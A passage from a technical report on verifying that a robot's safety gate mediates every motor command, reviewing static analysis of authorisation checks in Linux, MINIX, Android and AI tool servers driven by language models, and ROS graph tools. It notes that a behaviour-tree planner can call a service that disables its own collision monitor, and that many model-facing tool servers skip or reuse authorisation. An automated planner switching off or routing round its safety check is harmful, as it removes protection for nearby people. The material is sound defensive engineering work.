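2. Find the operations on the object that need authorisation, and the functions that contain them.
3. Find the function that performs the check.
4. Verify that, within this function, the operations come after the check.
5. Verify that no one assigns a new object to the variable after the check. If someone does, start again from that assignment.
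6. Find all the paths through function calls that lead from the initialising function to the operations.
7. Verify that each of these paths contains a check.

For steps 6 and 7, the researchers used CQUAL, a tool for type qualifiers in C. The kernel was too large to label by hand, so they modified a compiler to find the relevant variables and operations and wrote scripts to insert the labels. Their version of CQUAL was flow-insensitive, so after each check a script introduced a new variable labeled "checked" and substituted it for the old one in the lines below. This substitution is valid only if every path to those lines runs the check and no jump leads back from below the check to above it. The modified compiler tested both conditions on the control-flow graph, and the researchers handled the few exceptions by hand.

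CQUAL reported 524 errors in four parts of the kernel, counting each path of function calls along which an unchecked object could reach an operation. The networking code accounted for 431 of them. Most were false alarms. Many paths ended in functions that changed an object only to initialise it or to count how many programs were using it, and the researchers judged that these functions needed no check. Rerunning the analysis without 19 such functions left 126 errors. No tool verified the researchers' judgement, and someone has to review the excluded functions whenever a new kernel version changes them.

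The researchers showed that an attacker could exploit one of the errors. To lock a file, a program gives the kernel a number that stands for one of the program's open files. The kernel looked up the file, ran the check on it, and then passed on the number instead of the file. A later function looked up the number again and locked whatever file it found. Between the two lookups, a second thread of the attacker's program could make the number refer to another file. The attacker could therefore pass the check with their own file and lock one they were only allowed to read, such as the log of current users that Linux's login program also needs to lock. The interval was short, but the attacker could lengthen it by forcing the kernel to wait for data from memory. The researchers published a patch, which later versions of the kernel included.

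This violates identity. The dominator test would not have caught it, because a check did run on every path. A robot's gate has the same flaw if it approves "command 17 in the queue" and the sending code then fetches command 17 again, since the entry may have changed in between. The gate should forward the exact command it checked.

Two other groups of reports have counterparts on a robot, although the researchers didn't show that either group was exploitable. In one, a program that had mapped a file into its memory kept its access after the file's permissions changed, because the kernel checked only at the beginning. The Linux developers accepted this behavior and documented it. The other group involved operations that the kernel starts by itself, such as saving a crashed program's memory to disk. These operations don't go through the system calls, so they miss the checks there. The workshop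 robot's recovery routine belongs to this second group because it acts without a request from the planner.

Zhang and colleagues describe what their analysis could miss. It ignored global variables, which made up less than 2 per cent of the sensitive objects. When code took an object out of a larger data structure and assigned it to a checked variable, CQUAL wrongly treated the object as checked too. The researchers knew of a remedy but had not implemented it, so their results could miss violations for this reason. They also assumed that all access to the kernel's sensitive data goes through the types of object they had listed, and that programs enter functions only through normal calls.

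The paper says that the tools verified complete mediation for key data structures. That seems too strong for an analysis with 126 remaining reports and a known way to miss violations, and the study is more convincing as a search for bugs. It found one that testing would probably have missed, because ordinary programs don't swap files between a check and its use. In their companion study, Edwards and colleagues recorded checks and operations while the kernel ran, and found three misplaced or missing hooks in the file system. They regard the approaches as complementary. Static analysis can cover all paths that respect the language's types but raises more false alarms, while observation covers only what happens during the run. Observation also helped determine which checks each operation ought to have, which the static tools couldn't do.

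### MINIX 3

Four years later, Fraser and colleagues repeated the analysis on MINIX 3, a small operating system whose main services run as separate programs. They used a flow-sensitive version of CQUAL, which could change a variable's label after a check and didn't need the substitute variables. Analyzing about 25,000 lines took less than three seconds.

The preparation took much longer. Scripts inserted 873 labels, but the researchers had to place another 198 by hand because most of the checks in MINIX weren't in their own functions. In 19 of the 23 services they examined, both the check and the operation were ordinary lines of code, such as a comparison followed by an assignment. In 11 of those 19, the two labels ended up on adjacent lines, where a person could have seen without a tool that the order was right. A robot team can avoid most of this work by putting the check and the sending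 in separate functions from the start.

The labelling also led to a missed violation. If a program assigns an unlabelled value to a variable, CQUAL drops the variable's earlier label. When the variable then reaches an operation that requires "checked", the tool reports no error. The researchers therefore missed a call that sends signals to other programs, and found it only by reading the code. CQUAL is sound if the labels are complete, but it doesn't require them to be. Fraser and colleagues proposed a mode that treats everything unlabelled as unchecked, so that a missing label causes a false alarm instead of a missed violation. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same principle for access rules, which should deny access unless it is explicitly permitted.

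The researchers also came across another check-then-use flaw while deciding where to put their labels, though the tool didn't find it. Before running a file for a user, MINIX's process manager checked by name whether the user was allowed to run it, and then opened the file by name with its own, greater privileges. On many systems, a user could redirect the name to a forbidden file between the check and the opening. Nobody could exploit the flaw in MINIX because it didn't yet support the kind of link this requires, but the developers were planning to add such links in the next release.

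### Android and tool servers

On larger systems, it can be unclear which checks an operation needs. *ACMiner* (Gorski, Andow and colleagues, 2019) analysed the system services of Android 7.1.1, which offer 4,004 functions that apps can call. Android has no complete specification of the checks these functions should make, so the researchers compared similar functions. If most functions with certain checks also had a further one, the tool flagged those that lacked it. For example, two functions reported the restrictions on a user's account, but only one first checked that the caller was allowed to manage users.

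The tool flagged 246 functions, and the researchers found vulnerabilities in 28 of them. Comparing functions can't reveal a check that is missing from all of them. In one case the tool flagged a location function for differing from nine others, but the nine were wrong because they relied on a quick test whose documentation says it is unsuitable for security. Gorski and colleagues also recorded only whether a check exists. They had tried to capture the order of the checks and the comparisons they use, but complex services had too many checks for this to be feasible. The tool would therefore miss a program that sends the command first and checks it afterwards. The workshop robot has one gate and a short list of rules, so its team can write down the required checks instead of inferring them.

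A check can also come first and pass, yet protect nothing, if the requester can set the value it reads. *Beyond Sensitive APIs* (Deng, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a messaging app preinstalled on hundreds of millions of phones. Before changing certain properties of a stored message, the app read a field in the request to check whether it came from the program that synchronises messages. Any other app could fill in that field, and the researchers used this to alter text messages without permission. On the workshop robot, the equivalent would be a gate that lets a knife through if the executor's message contains `confirmed = true`. The permitted branch would dominate the sending, but the planner could still bypass confirmation by having the executor set the field.

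Their tool labels each check with what it verifies and what information it relies on, then assesses whether the check is sufficient for the operation. It reported 819 vulnerable paths in 1,750 preinstalled apps. Deng and colleagues examined 492 of these paths, chosen at random, and confirmed 468 as vulnerable.

AI tool servers are closer to robot planners in one respect, because a language model issues the requests in both. These servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which models call outside tools, for example to run a command or edit a file. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed 6,137 of them. Their tool finds the points where a request starts to run code, follows the paths to sensitive operations, and checks each path for authorisation. It classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4 per cent, as insecure because authorisation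 was missing or the server reused a stored one.

Stored authorisation is difficult for static analysis. The code has a check before the operation, but the check only reads a variable that someone else's approval may have set. The researchers couldn't always tell from the code whether an approval belonged to the current request, so in unclear cases they ran the server and observed whether a request went through without fresh authorisation. A robot's gate has the same defect if it stores "the joiner said yes" without recording which action the joiner approved, and it would pass every dominator test.

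*My Credentials, Please* (2026) also combines the two methods. It screens the code of tool servers for flaws in how they handle files, including the check-then-use flaw involving links that Fraser and colleagues found in MINIX. The findings are only candidates until a test on the running server confirms them.

### False alarms and missed violations

For a proof, a missed violation is much worse than a false alarm, which takes up someone's time but doesn't leave a way around the gate in a robot that its builders believe to be safe. A sound analysis avoids missed violations by reporting everything it can't rule out, which can produce a discouraging number of reports. In the Android study, only 30 of the 453 inconsistencies behind the 246 flagged functions were real vulnerabilities. At ten minutes per report, a developer would need about 87 hours to check the 524 errors in the Linux study, and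 someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real violation too.

Bug-finding tools often do the opposite and report only likely bugs. About 95 per cent of the reported paths that Deng and colleagues examined were vulnerable, which is excellent for a company that wants to fix its apps. But this percentage doesn't measure how many vulnerable paths the tool missed, and a proof requires that number to be zero.

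Unlike these researchers, who had to analyze Linux, MINIX and Android as they were, robot developers can change their own program until a sound analysis reports no warnings. If the tool can't determine that a debugging branch never runs, they can delete the branch. If it can't trace a command through a shared data structure, they can pass the command directly. Removing false alarms this way also simplifies the code, which makes it easier for people to check.

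An analysis that reports no problems is convincing only if it has examined the whole program. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately vulnerable tool servers. The static analyser detected both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it couldn't properly read JavaScript. Running the servers exposed all seven. If a robot's gate and recovery routine are written in different languages, an analyser that can properly read only one of them could likewise miss a problem in the other.

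A tool may also fail to find the places where outside requests enter the program. According to *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), developers of MCP servers connect requests to code in so many different ways that existing analysers have trouble recognising the entry points. The tool that Huang, Dai and colleagues built for this purpose still missed 19 of 321 entry points in a sample of Python projects, so its analysis did not cover what those 19 do. In the six-block program, this would be like leaving out of the graph a second entry that leads straight to S.

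The team can catch some of these failures by planting a violation. It restores the old jump from recovery to the sending code in a test copy of the program and runs the analysis. If the tool doesn't report the jump, the analysis isn't covering that part of the code, and its earlier clean result can't be trusted. Reporting the jump shows only that the tool can find this one violation, because soundness still depends on the tool's design and on complete labels.

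## How is the proof extended to a robot made of many communicating programs?

In the six-block program, recovery was one of several branches, and a search of the control-flow graph found the bypass. On the actual workshop robot, recovery is a separate node. Control-flow graphs and types such as `PermittedCommand` cover only one program, so the team also needs a proof about the connections between programs.

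### Cutting the graph at the gate

The team draws each node and each topic as a point, with an arrow from every publisher to its topic and from every topic to its subscribers. ROS developers call the result the computation graph. The condition to prove is that, without the gate, no route leads from the planner to the driver. The workshop robot has four topics that matter here:

| Topic | Publishers | Subscribers |
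|---|---|---|
| `/actions` | Planner | Executor |
| `/requests` | Executor | Gate |
| `/stuck` | Executor | Recovery |
| `/motor` | Gate, recovery | Driver |

After deleting the gate, the search still finds a route: planner, `/actions`, executor, `/stuck`, recovery, `/motor`, driver. The condition fails.

Yet every program passes its own analysis. The executor publishes its commands only to `/requests`. In the gate, the permitted branch dominates the line that publishes to `/motor`. The driver turns the commands it receives into current. Recovery publishes a well-formed message on an existing topic, and it contains no gate, so its analysis has no check to verify. The violation arises only because the gate and recovery both publish to `/motor`. If the team moves recovery's output to `/requests`, deleting the gate leaves `/motor` without a publisher, and the condition holds.

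To establish complete mediation, the search should start at every node except the gate and the driver, not just at the planner, because a joystick node or a leftover test script can send commands without any message from the planner. This simplifies the condition to requiring that only the gate can send on the channels through which the driver accepts commands.

Those channels include the driver's speed-scaling parameter. It needs its own arrow because nodes can change one another's parameters at run time, as *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) notes. But a graph with every possible arrow produces false alarms, because a search that follows ROS 2's system-wide topic `/parameter_events` finds a route between almost any two nodes. The team can leave out the arrow from this topic to the driver if it shows from the driver's code that these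 messages never affect the motors.

The cut condition shows that commands reach the driver only from the gate, and the analysis of the gate's code shows that the gate publishes a command only after a yes.

### Extracting the graph from source code

A hand-drawn graph would probably omit recovery's arrow to `/motor`, since the team has forgotten about it. *Static-time Extraction and Analysis of the ROS Computation Graph*, by Santos, Cunha and Macedo, describes how HAROS builds the graph from the robot's files without running them. HAROS reads the user's list of launch files in order and records the nodes they would start. It uses the build files to match each node to its source code, then searches that code for calls that create publishers and subscribers. If a call takes the topic's name from a variable, HAROS works backwards through the program to find the value.

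Finally, HAROS applies remappings, which are launch-file instructions that replace one topic name with another. A program may be written to publish to `/motor` but be remapped to `/requests`, or the other way round. An engineer who reads only the source code can therefore get the graph wrong, and a one-line change to a launch file can create a bypass without changing any program.

HAROS can find recovery's publisher even though recovery creates it only when the robot is stuck. The call that creates the publisher is inside an `if` statement, so HAROS marks the connection as conditional. The generator in *Modeling Components and Connections in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) instead starts each launch file, waits two seconds, and records the publishers and subscribers it finds. It would miss recovery's publisher because it would shut the workshop robot down 28 seconds before recovery could create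 it.

Users can then query the extracted graph. Santos and colleagues give the example of checking that every topic has at most one publisher, a common guideline. This query would report `/motor`, but it differs from the cut condition. It would also report a diagnostics topic that two sensors harmlessly publish to, and it would miss a driver that listens to a second topic on which recovery is the only publisher. Another of their queries, which is closer to the cut condition, follows connections over any number of steps to check whether every node's output eventually reaches the robot's base. A team could adapt it to delete the gate and list the nodes whose output still reaches the driver.

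The answer is only as reliable as the graph. HAROS needed seven hints from users to complete one graph of the TurtleBot2, a research robot, and 13 for AgRob V16, a vineyard robot. Four of the 13 concerned a Python node that HAROS could not yet analyze. The researchers compared the graphs with the code and the running robots and found that HAROS detected most connections, but a proof needs all of them. HAROS did not follow tf2, a library through which nodes share the positions of the robot's parts, so some nodes that influence one another appeared unconnected. When HAROS can't determine a topic's name, it still shows a wildcard, which a cautious team can treat as a possible `/motor`.

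HAROS was also written for ROS 1, which reached the end of its life in May 2025. Some newer tools for ROS 2, including the one in *Modeling and Recovering Hierarchical Structural Architectures of ROS 2 Systems* (2026), use language models to reconstruct the graph from source code and launch files. *Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems* (2026) first lists the nodes and describes how the launch files depend on one another, which gives the model more reliable input. Such a graph can help engineers understand a robot, but a proof shouldn't rely on it because a language model may leave out a publisher without warning.

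### Checking what the nodes do together

The graph shows which nodes can communicate, but not whether a bumper message leads to a stop. HAROS's rule language expresses the requirement that it does as `globally: /bumper causes /stop_cmd`. To check such rules across several nodes, Carvalho and colleagues wrote a plug-in that translates the graph and the rules into Electrum, a specification language whose model checker searches a model's possible traces for one that violates a rule.

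In the Electrum model, each node has an inbox and an outbox. A message in an outbox eventually reaches every subscriber, possibly at different times, and nodes receive only messages that were sent. The developer describes what each node does in the same rule language, and the model checker assumes these descriptions are true.

Suppose a robot's controller turns bumper messages into stop commands, and a second node forwards those commands to the base. To prove that every bumper message leads to a stop at the base, the developer must describe both steps. If the forwarding node is not described, the model checker can produce a trace in which that node never forwards the stop command. Even with both descriptions, the proof shows only that the stop comes eventually, because the plug-in does not handle time limits.

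The workshop team would want a rule in the other direction, that a handover requires a confirmation:

`globally: /motor{action="handover"} as m requires /confirm{id=$m.id}`

If nobody has described recovery, the model allows it to publish anything on `/motor` at any time, and the model checker finds a violation. A missing description therefore causes an alarm rather than a missed violation. A wrong description is more dangerous. *Analysis of Message Passing Software Using Electrum* (Carvalho, 2020), the thesis behind the plug-in, warns that wrong descriptions can lead to false results and recommends testing each node first. The static analysis of the gate's code supports the gate's description more strongly than tests would. Descriptions can also contradict one another, in which case no trace satisfies them all and every rule appears to hold. The team can guard against this by asking the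 model checker for a trace in which an approved command reaches the driver.

Carvalho and colleagues tried the plug-in on AgRob V16, a robot that works alongside people in steep vineyards. They and the robot's developers wrote 30 rules describing nine nodes and four rules for the whole system. They checked the four rules in a minimal configuration and in one with localisation and navigation. Under one rule, the robot may turn on the spot only if a laser has detected something within 40 centimetres or the operator has switched to joystick control. This rule failed in the navigation configuration because accumulated localisation errors could lead the path planner to turn the robot without any laser message.

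The plug-in examines only traces up to a chosen size, which in this evaluation meant at most ten distinct states and between two and 14 messages and values. With two messages and two values, it missed the violation of the turning rule, but with four of each, it found the violation in 8.6 seconds. At the largest size, each check took between 91 and 142 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor, which is fast enough to run after every change to the code. But a rule that holds at size 14 could fail at size 15, so these results are weaker than the invariant proofs described earlier. The plug-in also ignores services, parameters and tf2.

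The thesis adds a rule that resembles human confirmation. The base may drive forward at speed only after the operator presses one of two mode buttons. Carvalho expected the rule to hold in the minimal configuration but fail with navigation switched on, since the robot then drives itself. It failed in both. The rule was probably too strict, because the description of the safety controller also allows such speeds after the operator presses either of two other buttons.

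### Queues and lost stops

A correct graph doesn't guarantee that messages arrive. In ROS 1, messages wait in queues of limited length, and when a queue is full, a new message replaces the oldest one. On the workshop robot, the replaced message could be the signal that someone has pressed the stop button. The gate would then keep approving commands, even though every connection is correct.

Halder, Proença and colleagues model these queues with timed automata in *Formal Verification of ROS-based Robotic Applications using Timed-Automata*. A timed automaton is a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that can delay a transition or force it to happen by a deadline. For example, a publisher's automaton sends a message whenever its clock reaches 8 and then resets the clock to zero. The model checker UPPAAL explores the combined behaviour of all the automata.

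In their small example, two publishers send messages through one channel to a subscriber. Each queue holds five messages, and the channel needs three to four time units per message. When one publisher sends every 8 units and the other every 7, UPPAAL finds that the queues can overflow. Messages back up on the publishers' side because the two publishers send 15 messages in 56 units, and the channel can need 60 units to transmit them. When both publishers send every 8 units, their queues no longer overflow. The subscriber's queue still overflows if the subscriber empties it every 18 units, but not if it does so every 17.

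The researchers then modelled Kobuki, a small research robot whose safety controller receives messages from wheel, bumper and cliff sensors. Each sensor's queue could hold 12 messages. With suitable timing, no queue overflowed when handling a message took one or two time units, but all three overflowed when it took four to five. If the wheel sensor's queue can overflow, the controller may never register that a wheel has dropped over an edge.

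UPPAAL can also help justify the time limit δ in the latching formula, but only if the times in the model are accurate. Halder and colleagues extracted them from the code by hand, and a team using ROS 2 would have to model its different communication layer. The workshop team can reduce the problem through the way the stop button reports its state. The button stays down until someone releases it, so its node can publish "pressed" or "released" fifty times a second, and the gate can treat silence as a stop. A newer "pressed" message can then replace an older one without losing information.

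Kobuki's multiplexer, the node that chooses between several sources of velocity commands, gives the safety controller priority over a node that drives the robot around at random. But each source has a timer, and a source loses its priority if it sends nothing before the timer runs out. If the safety controller crashes, the multiplexer will then let the random commands through. AgRob V16 also has a multiplexer, which receives commands from the joystick, the path planner and the safety controller. On that robot, deleting the safety controller leaves a route to the motors, so a proof of complete mediation would have to treat the multiplexer as the gate.

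### Making the graph binding

Even a complete graph describes the robot only as the team analysed it. *SROS* (2016), a paper on security for ROS 1, points out that ROS doesn't guarantee that the graph stays the same after deployment. Anyone who connects a laptop to the robot's network can start another publisher on `/motor`.

ROS 2 can prevent this. By default, it sends messages through a communication layer called DDS, which has a security extension. ROS 2 uses the extension to verify participants' identities, restrict the topics they may use, and encrypt their messages (Fazzari, 2019, *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*). The features and tools that set this up are called SROS2. Each process gets a signed permissions file. In the example in ROS 2's *Setting access controls*, the file lists the topics on which a program may publish and denies all others. If someone remaps the program's output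 to an unlisted topic, the program doesn't start.

On the workshop robot, only the gate's file would allow publishing on `/motor`. If recovery still contained the old line of code, its attempt to create the publisher would fail after thirty seconds, and the robot would stay where it was instead of reversing into the joiner.

The permission files also make the proof easier. HAROS may miss a publisher, but if the default is to deny, a publisher that no file permits can't send anything. The team can therefore check the cut condition on a few short files instead of the whole source code. It has to read their wildcards carefully, since a pattern meant for something else might also match `/motor`, and it must restrict access to the driver's parameters in the same way. HAROS is still useful for finding in advance which nodes the permissions will break.

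This works only if the security features are on. They are off by default, and even when they are on, ROS 2 by default starts a misconfigured program without protection. An unprotected recovery node could not reach a protected driver, because protected and unprotected participants don't communicate. The greater danger is that the driver starts unprotected, perhaps because someone mistyped the path to its files. It would then ignore the gate's messages and accept commands from any unprotected program. The setting `Enforce` prevents such a driver from starting.

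The team should also base the permissions on the graph it has proved. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) presents a command that generates a policy from the running robot. This saves a lot of work, but the command records whatever connections it finds. If the robot is stuck when the command runs, the policy could let recovery publish on `/motor`.

ROS 2 also assigns permissions to processes rather than nodes. It can run several nodes in one process to save computing power, and *ROS 2 Security Enclaves* (White and Arguedas, 2020) explains that these nodes share one identity, one set of permissions and the same memory. If the planner runs in the gate's process, it can publish wherever the gate can. The gate therefore needs its own process. The operating system must also keep other programs from reading the gate's private key, since a program that starts with the gate's security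 files gets the gate's permissions.

### The Nav2 collision monitor

On real robots, Nav2's collision monitor occupies the gate's position. It compares sensor data with zones around the robot, then passes each velocity command on unchanged, slows it down or replaces it with a stop. The check takes about 4 to 5 milliseconds for a laser scan and up to about 20 for a cloud of 24,000 points. According to Nav2, the monitor does not provide hard real-time safety certification. Its stop ends when the obstacle disappears, so it isn't a safety stop as this report uses the term.

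Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* tells users to set up something close to the cut condition. The monitor must be the last node in the chain, the one that publishes to the robot's velocity topic, `cmd_vel`. Users must redirect the output of whichever node previously came last to the monitor's input. The monitor can't enforce this because it doesn't receive commands that other nodes publish directly to `cmd_vel`. That is why Michael could get his robot moving again by bypassing the monitor.

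Someone following the tutorial could repeat the workshop robot's mistake. Nav2's velocity smoother, which evens out changes in speed, normally publishes to `cmd_vel`, and the user has to delete a remapping from a launch file to send its output to the monitor instead. If the user forgets, the smoother's commands go straight to the robot, bypassing the monitor. The robot still drives normally, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone steps in front of it. The server for manoeuvres such as turning on the spot, which caused gregory_sin's problem, also publishes velocity commands, so the team has to check its output too.

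Access control could rule out these bypasses, but not with Nav2's default settings. Those settings run all of Nav2's nodes in a single process, and the collision monitor's launch file also defaults to a shared process, so DDS permissions can't distinguish the monitor from the nodes it is supposed to check. The launch argument `use_composition:=False` starts the nodes in separate processes.

A planner may also be able to switch the monitor off. In August 2025, the contributor armgits (2025) proposed a service that enables or disables the whole monitor, and *ToggleCollisionMonitor* documents a behaviour-tree node that calls it. A task planner that is a behaviour tree can therefore disable its own gate. Other nodes can weaken the monitor without disabling it if its zones are configured to change shape in response to messages on a topic, because a very small stop zone will rarely trigger a stop.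 In both cases, every command still goes through the monitor, so the cut condition holds even though the protection is gone. The workshop team therefore has to restrict who can change the gate's settings as strictly as who can publish on `/motor`.

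## What do dynamic dispatch and reconfiguration do to the proof?

The dominator test and the cut condition each search a graph, so they can only find a bypass that the graph contains. Dynamic dispatch and reconfiguration often give real robots paths that are missing from their graphs. With dynamic dispatch, a program chooses which function to call while it runs, so the source text doesn't determine the choice. Reconfiguration changes the robot's components, connections or parameters after the team has analysed them.

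### Why no tool can always draw the exact call graph

An exact call graph would contain a call if and only if some execution makes that call. Suppose a program consists of two lines:

```
run_some_other_program();
back_away();
```

The exact call graph contains the call to `back_away` only if the other program eventually finishes. A tool that always drew exact graphs could therefore tell whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. Because the problem is undecidable, tools usually compute a graph that contains every real call and some spurious ones, as *Building Call Graph of WebAssembly Programs via Abstract Semantics* (2024) explains. This limit applies to tools that must handle every program, so a short gate without dynamic features can still have an obvious call graph.

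When a sound analysis can't determine which function a call reaches, it includes every possible target in its graph. If no path in this larger graph avoids the gate, no path in the real program does either. The extra paths can cause false alarms, and the number of false alarms depends on how the program chooses its functions.

Object-oriented programs mostly use virtual methods. The workshop robot's executor might keep a list of actions and call `action->run()` on each one. The object's class determines whether the robot drives, picks something up or backs away. *Certificate Enhanced Data-Flow Analysis* (2018) uses the program's class hierarchy to estimate which classes the object could belong to. If a class called `BackAway` writes directly to the driver, such an analysis raises an alarm even if the executor's list never contains a `BackAway` object. *The Dynamics of Software Composition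 Analysis* (2019) cites a measurement in which, on average, 25.5 per cent of the call chains in static graphs could never occur.

C and C++ programs can also store a function's address in a variable and call whatever the variable points to. An analysis can assume that such a call could reach any function of the right type. On a robot, this assumption may rule out very few functions, since dozens might take a command and return nothing.

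A callback is a function that a program gives to a library to call later. The gate's function for handling "stop pressed" messages is a callback, so none of the gate's own code calls it. A tool that doesn't model the ROS library could treat this function as dead code and ignore whatever it publishes. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) gives an Android example in which an app calls `execute()` and the framework then runs `doInBackground`. A sound analysis has to treat every callback as an entry point that the library may call at any time and in any order.

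With plugins, the possible call targets may not be in the code. The program reads a name, often from a configuration file, and loads the class or library with that name. Smaragdakis, a program analysis researcher at the University of Athens, points out that assuming the program could load any class is too imprecise, and that it may load further classes later. If the team doesn't know which plugins the robot will have, the only sound assumption is that a plugin might do anything its process can do.

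Python programs can look up a function by a name they compute, as in `getattr(arm, action)(speed)`. *NoCFG* (2021) notes that matching calls to functions by name is both imprecise and unsound for Python. For example, after `go = driver.send`, the call `go(command)` reaches the driver even though no function is named `go`.

The team cannot analyse code in advance if it is generated at run time, such as scripts that a language model writes for the robot or strings that a program passes to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. As with unknown plugins, the team can only limit what the process can do.

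### Tools that skip the difficult features

Most tools don't make these cautious assumptions. According to *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by program-analysis researchers, every realistic whole-program tool they know of makes some deliberately unsound choices. They call an analysis "soundy" if it covers all the behaviour of most language features but leaves out a few that experts know to be difficult. A soundy tool may treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can determine the string being evaluated. Tools make these choices because assuming that every reflective call could reach every function would make the call graph too imprecise to be useful and often too large to compute.

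The manifesto defends this approach for uses that can tolerate missed behaviour, such as code editors and bug detectors. A proof about a gate can't tolerate missed behaviour, but a robot team that uses an ordinary analyser will probably get a soundy one.

Samhi and colleagues ran 1,000 Android apps and compared the methods that executed with the static call graphs from 13 analysers. On average, the analysers missed 61 per cent of the methods that ran, and even in the best case they missed at least 40 per cent. The more precise call graphs were also less sound. These percentages don't carry over to a small gate, because Android apps depend heavily on a large framework, though ROS nodes also rely on callbacks from a library. An unsound tool can still produce false alarms. *Call Me Maybe* (2025) cites results in which the analyser WALA found only 62 per cent of the real calls in JavaScript code,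 and 70 per cent of the calls in its graphs were false.

Users usually get no warning when a static analyser omits a call. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) shows this with a tiny Java program that stores the name "Target" in a variable, loads the class of that name and calls one of its methods. Even with full support for reflection switched on, the analyser OPAL omits the call because it only accepts a class name written directly into the loading instruction, and it doesn't report the omission.

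Rafieian and colleagues found 1,459 calls that happened at run time but were missing from the static call graphs built by OPAL and two other Java analysers. One cause was implicit exceptions, such as the error Java raises when a program uses a null reference. WALA's maintainers said they left these exceptions out as an intentional trade-off. If a gate were analysed this way, the analysis could miss a bypass through an error handler.

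### A plugin and a remapping that break the proof

Suppose the team has repaired the workshop robot. Recovery publishes to `/requests`, only the gate has permission to publish to `/motor`, and the gate's code passes the dominator test.

The gate smooths approved commands with a plugin whose name it reads from a parameter file. During the analysis, the file named `simple_ramp`, which takes a command and returns a gentler one. Six months later, a colleague installs `fine_ramp` to make the arm less jerky. The new plugin creates its own publisher on `/motor` and sends fifty intermediate speeds a second until the arm reaches the approved speed. The joiner presses the stop button halfway through. The gate rejects all further requests and sends a zero-speed command, but up to 20 milliseconds later the plugin's next message starts the arm again.

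This violates latching even though the gate's code is unchanged. The permitted branch still dominates the gate's own publishing line, and the gate is still the only node that publishes to `/motor`. The permissions don't prevent this because the plugin runs in the gate's process.

The remapping comes from a test bench where the team tries out the arm without a gate. The bench's launch file contains this line:

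`<remap from="/requests" to="/motor"/>`

Someone includes the file in the robot's main launch file to get its camera settings, which also applies the remapping. The executor and recovery now publish straight to the driver, while the gate runs but receives nothing. If the team enforces the permissions, the executor won't start. Otherwise, the robot works normally except that it never asks for confirmation.

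Remapping an input can be harder to notice. In simulation, the gate subscribes to `/sim/stop_button`, where a simulated button publishes "released" fifty times a second. If that remapping reaches the real robot, every command still goes through the gate and the cut condition holds, but pressing the real button does nothing. The rule that silence counts as a stop doesn't help, because the simulated button keeps publishing. The permissions therefore have to limit what the gate may subscribe to as well as what it may publish.

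Launch parameters can have similar effects, because they may determine which nodes start and what their topics are called. A node that joins late, such as a diagnostic program that a technician starts by hand, isn't in any launch file, so it will be missing from a graph built from those files. A software update can also change the gate without changing its source code, by replacing a shared library that the gate uses.

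Developers make such mistakes in practice. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl, 2024) sorts 228 questions from a ROS help forum into 50 kinds of misconfiguration, 27 of which existing detection techniques didn't cover. One kind is "conflicting publishers", where several nodes publish to a topic meant for one publisher and may send contradictory instructions. Another is including an unsuitable launch file. The sample shows which mistakes occur but not how common each is among working robots.

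### ROSDiscover

*ROSDiscover* (Timperley, Dürschmid and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of a real robot's graph static analysis can recover. The tool handles ROS 1 programs written in C++ and works in three stages:

1. It finds the calls in each node that create publishers, subscribers and services or read parameters. It then summarises every function that can lead to such a call. A summary might state that a function creates a publisher whose topic is the function's second argument.
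2. Like HAROS, it reads the launch files to find out which nodes start and how. It fills the parameters and remappings into the summaries and connects publishers and subscribers that use the same topic name.
3. It checks the resulting graph against logical rules. For example, it reports a publisher without subscribers if some subscriber with a similar topic name and message type has no publisher.

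The third stage targets faults like one in Autoware.AI, a framework for self-driving vehicles. Its developers shortened several topic names in the publishing node but forgot to update the three nodes that subscribed to them. Those nodes received no data, and the developers took two months to find and fix the fault. On the workshop robot, the same mistake could keep the stop button's signal from reaching the gate.

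When ROSDiscover can't determine a value, it marks the value as "top", meaning it could be anything. Developers can then describe the node by hand. The researchers wrote 15 such descriptions, averaging about 29 lines, ten of them for nodes associated with the Gazebo simulator.

| System | Calls with an unknown argument | Nodes with such a call | Observed elements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRally | 13.33% | 16.00% | 0 of 13 |
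| Autoware | 14.51% | 32.06% | Not compared |
| Fetch | 1.94% | 1.08% | Not compared |
| Husky | 2.69% | 2.86% | 3 of 19 |
| TurtleBot | 14.62% | 1.92% | 1 of 12 |
| All | 12.63% | 15.19% | 4 of 44 (9.09%) |

The first two columns of figures cover 1,306 calls in 507 nodes and exclude 29 nodes on which the analysis crashed. The published example of an unresolvable call comes from AutoRally, a platform for research on autonomous driving. Its chassis node loops through a list of sources that may command the vehicle, appends `/chassisCommand` to each source's name and subscribes to the resulting topic. The list changes during execution, so ROSDiscover can't determine which topics the chassis listens to. This is about the worst place for a gap in a proof of complete mediation, because the vehicle accepts actuator commands through these topics.

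For the last column, the researchers ran three of the systems in simulation and compared what they observed with the recovered graphs, including the handwritten parts. The graphs lacked two of 20 publishers and two of 16 subscribers, mainly because the static analysis hadn't reached plugins and libraries that the robots loaded at run time. Four omissions are too few to estimate a reliable rate. The comparison also leaves out any publisher that the analysis missed and that never appeared during the runs, which could easily happen with the workshop robot's recovery publisher.

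Husky had few unknown arguments but the most missing elements, whereas AutoRally had many unknown arguments and no missing elements. A low number of unknowns is therefore poor evidence that the graph is complete. When the analysis never reaches a plugin's code, it cannot mark any calls there as unknown.

Timperley and colleagues tested ROSDiscover on 19 real misconfigurations. It detected eight and would have needed a more complete graph to find another eight. It also raised 15 alarms on the three running systems. They counted these alarms as false because they assumed the systems were correct. They conclude that static analysis alone is not viable for realistic systems that rely heavily on plugins.

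### What later tools miss

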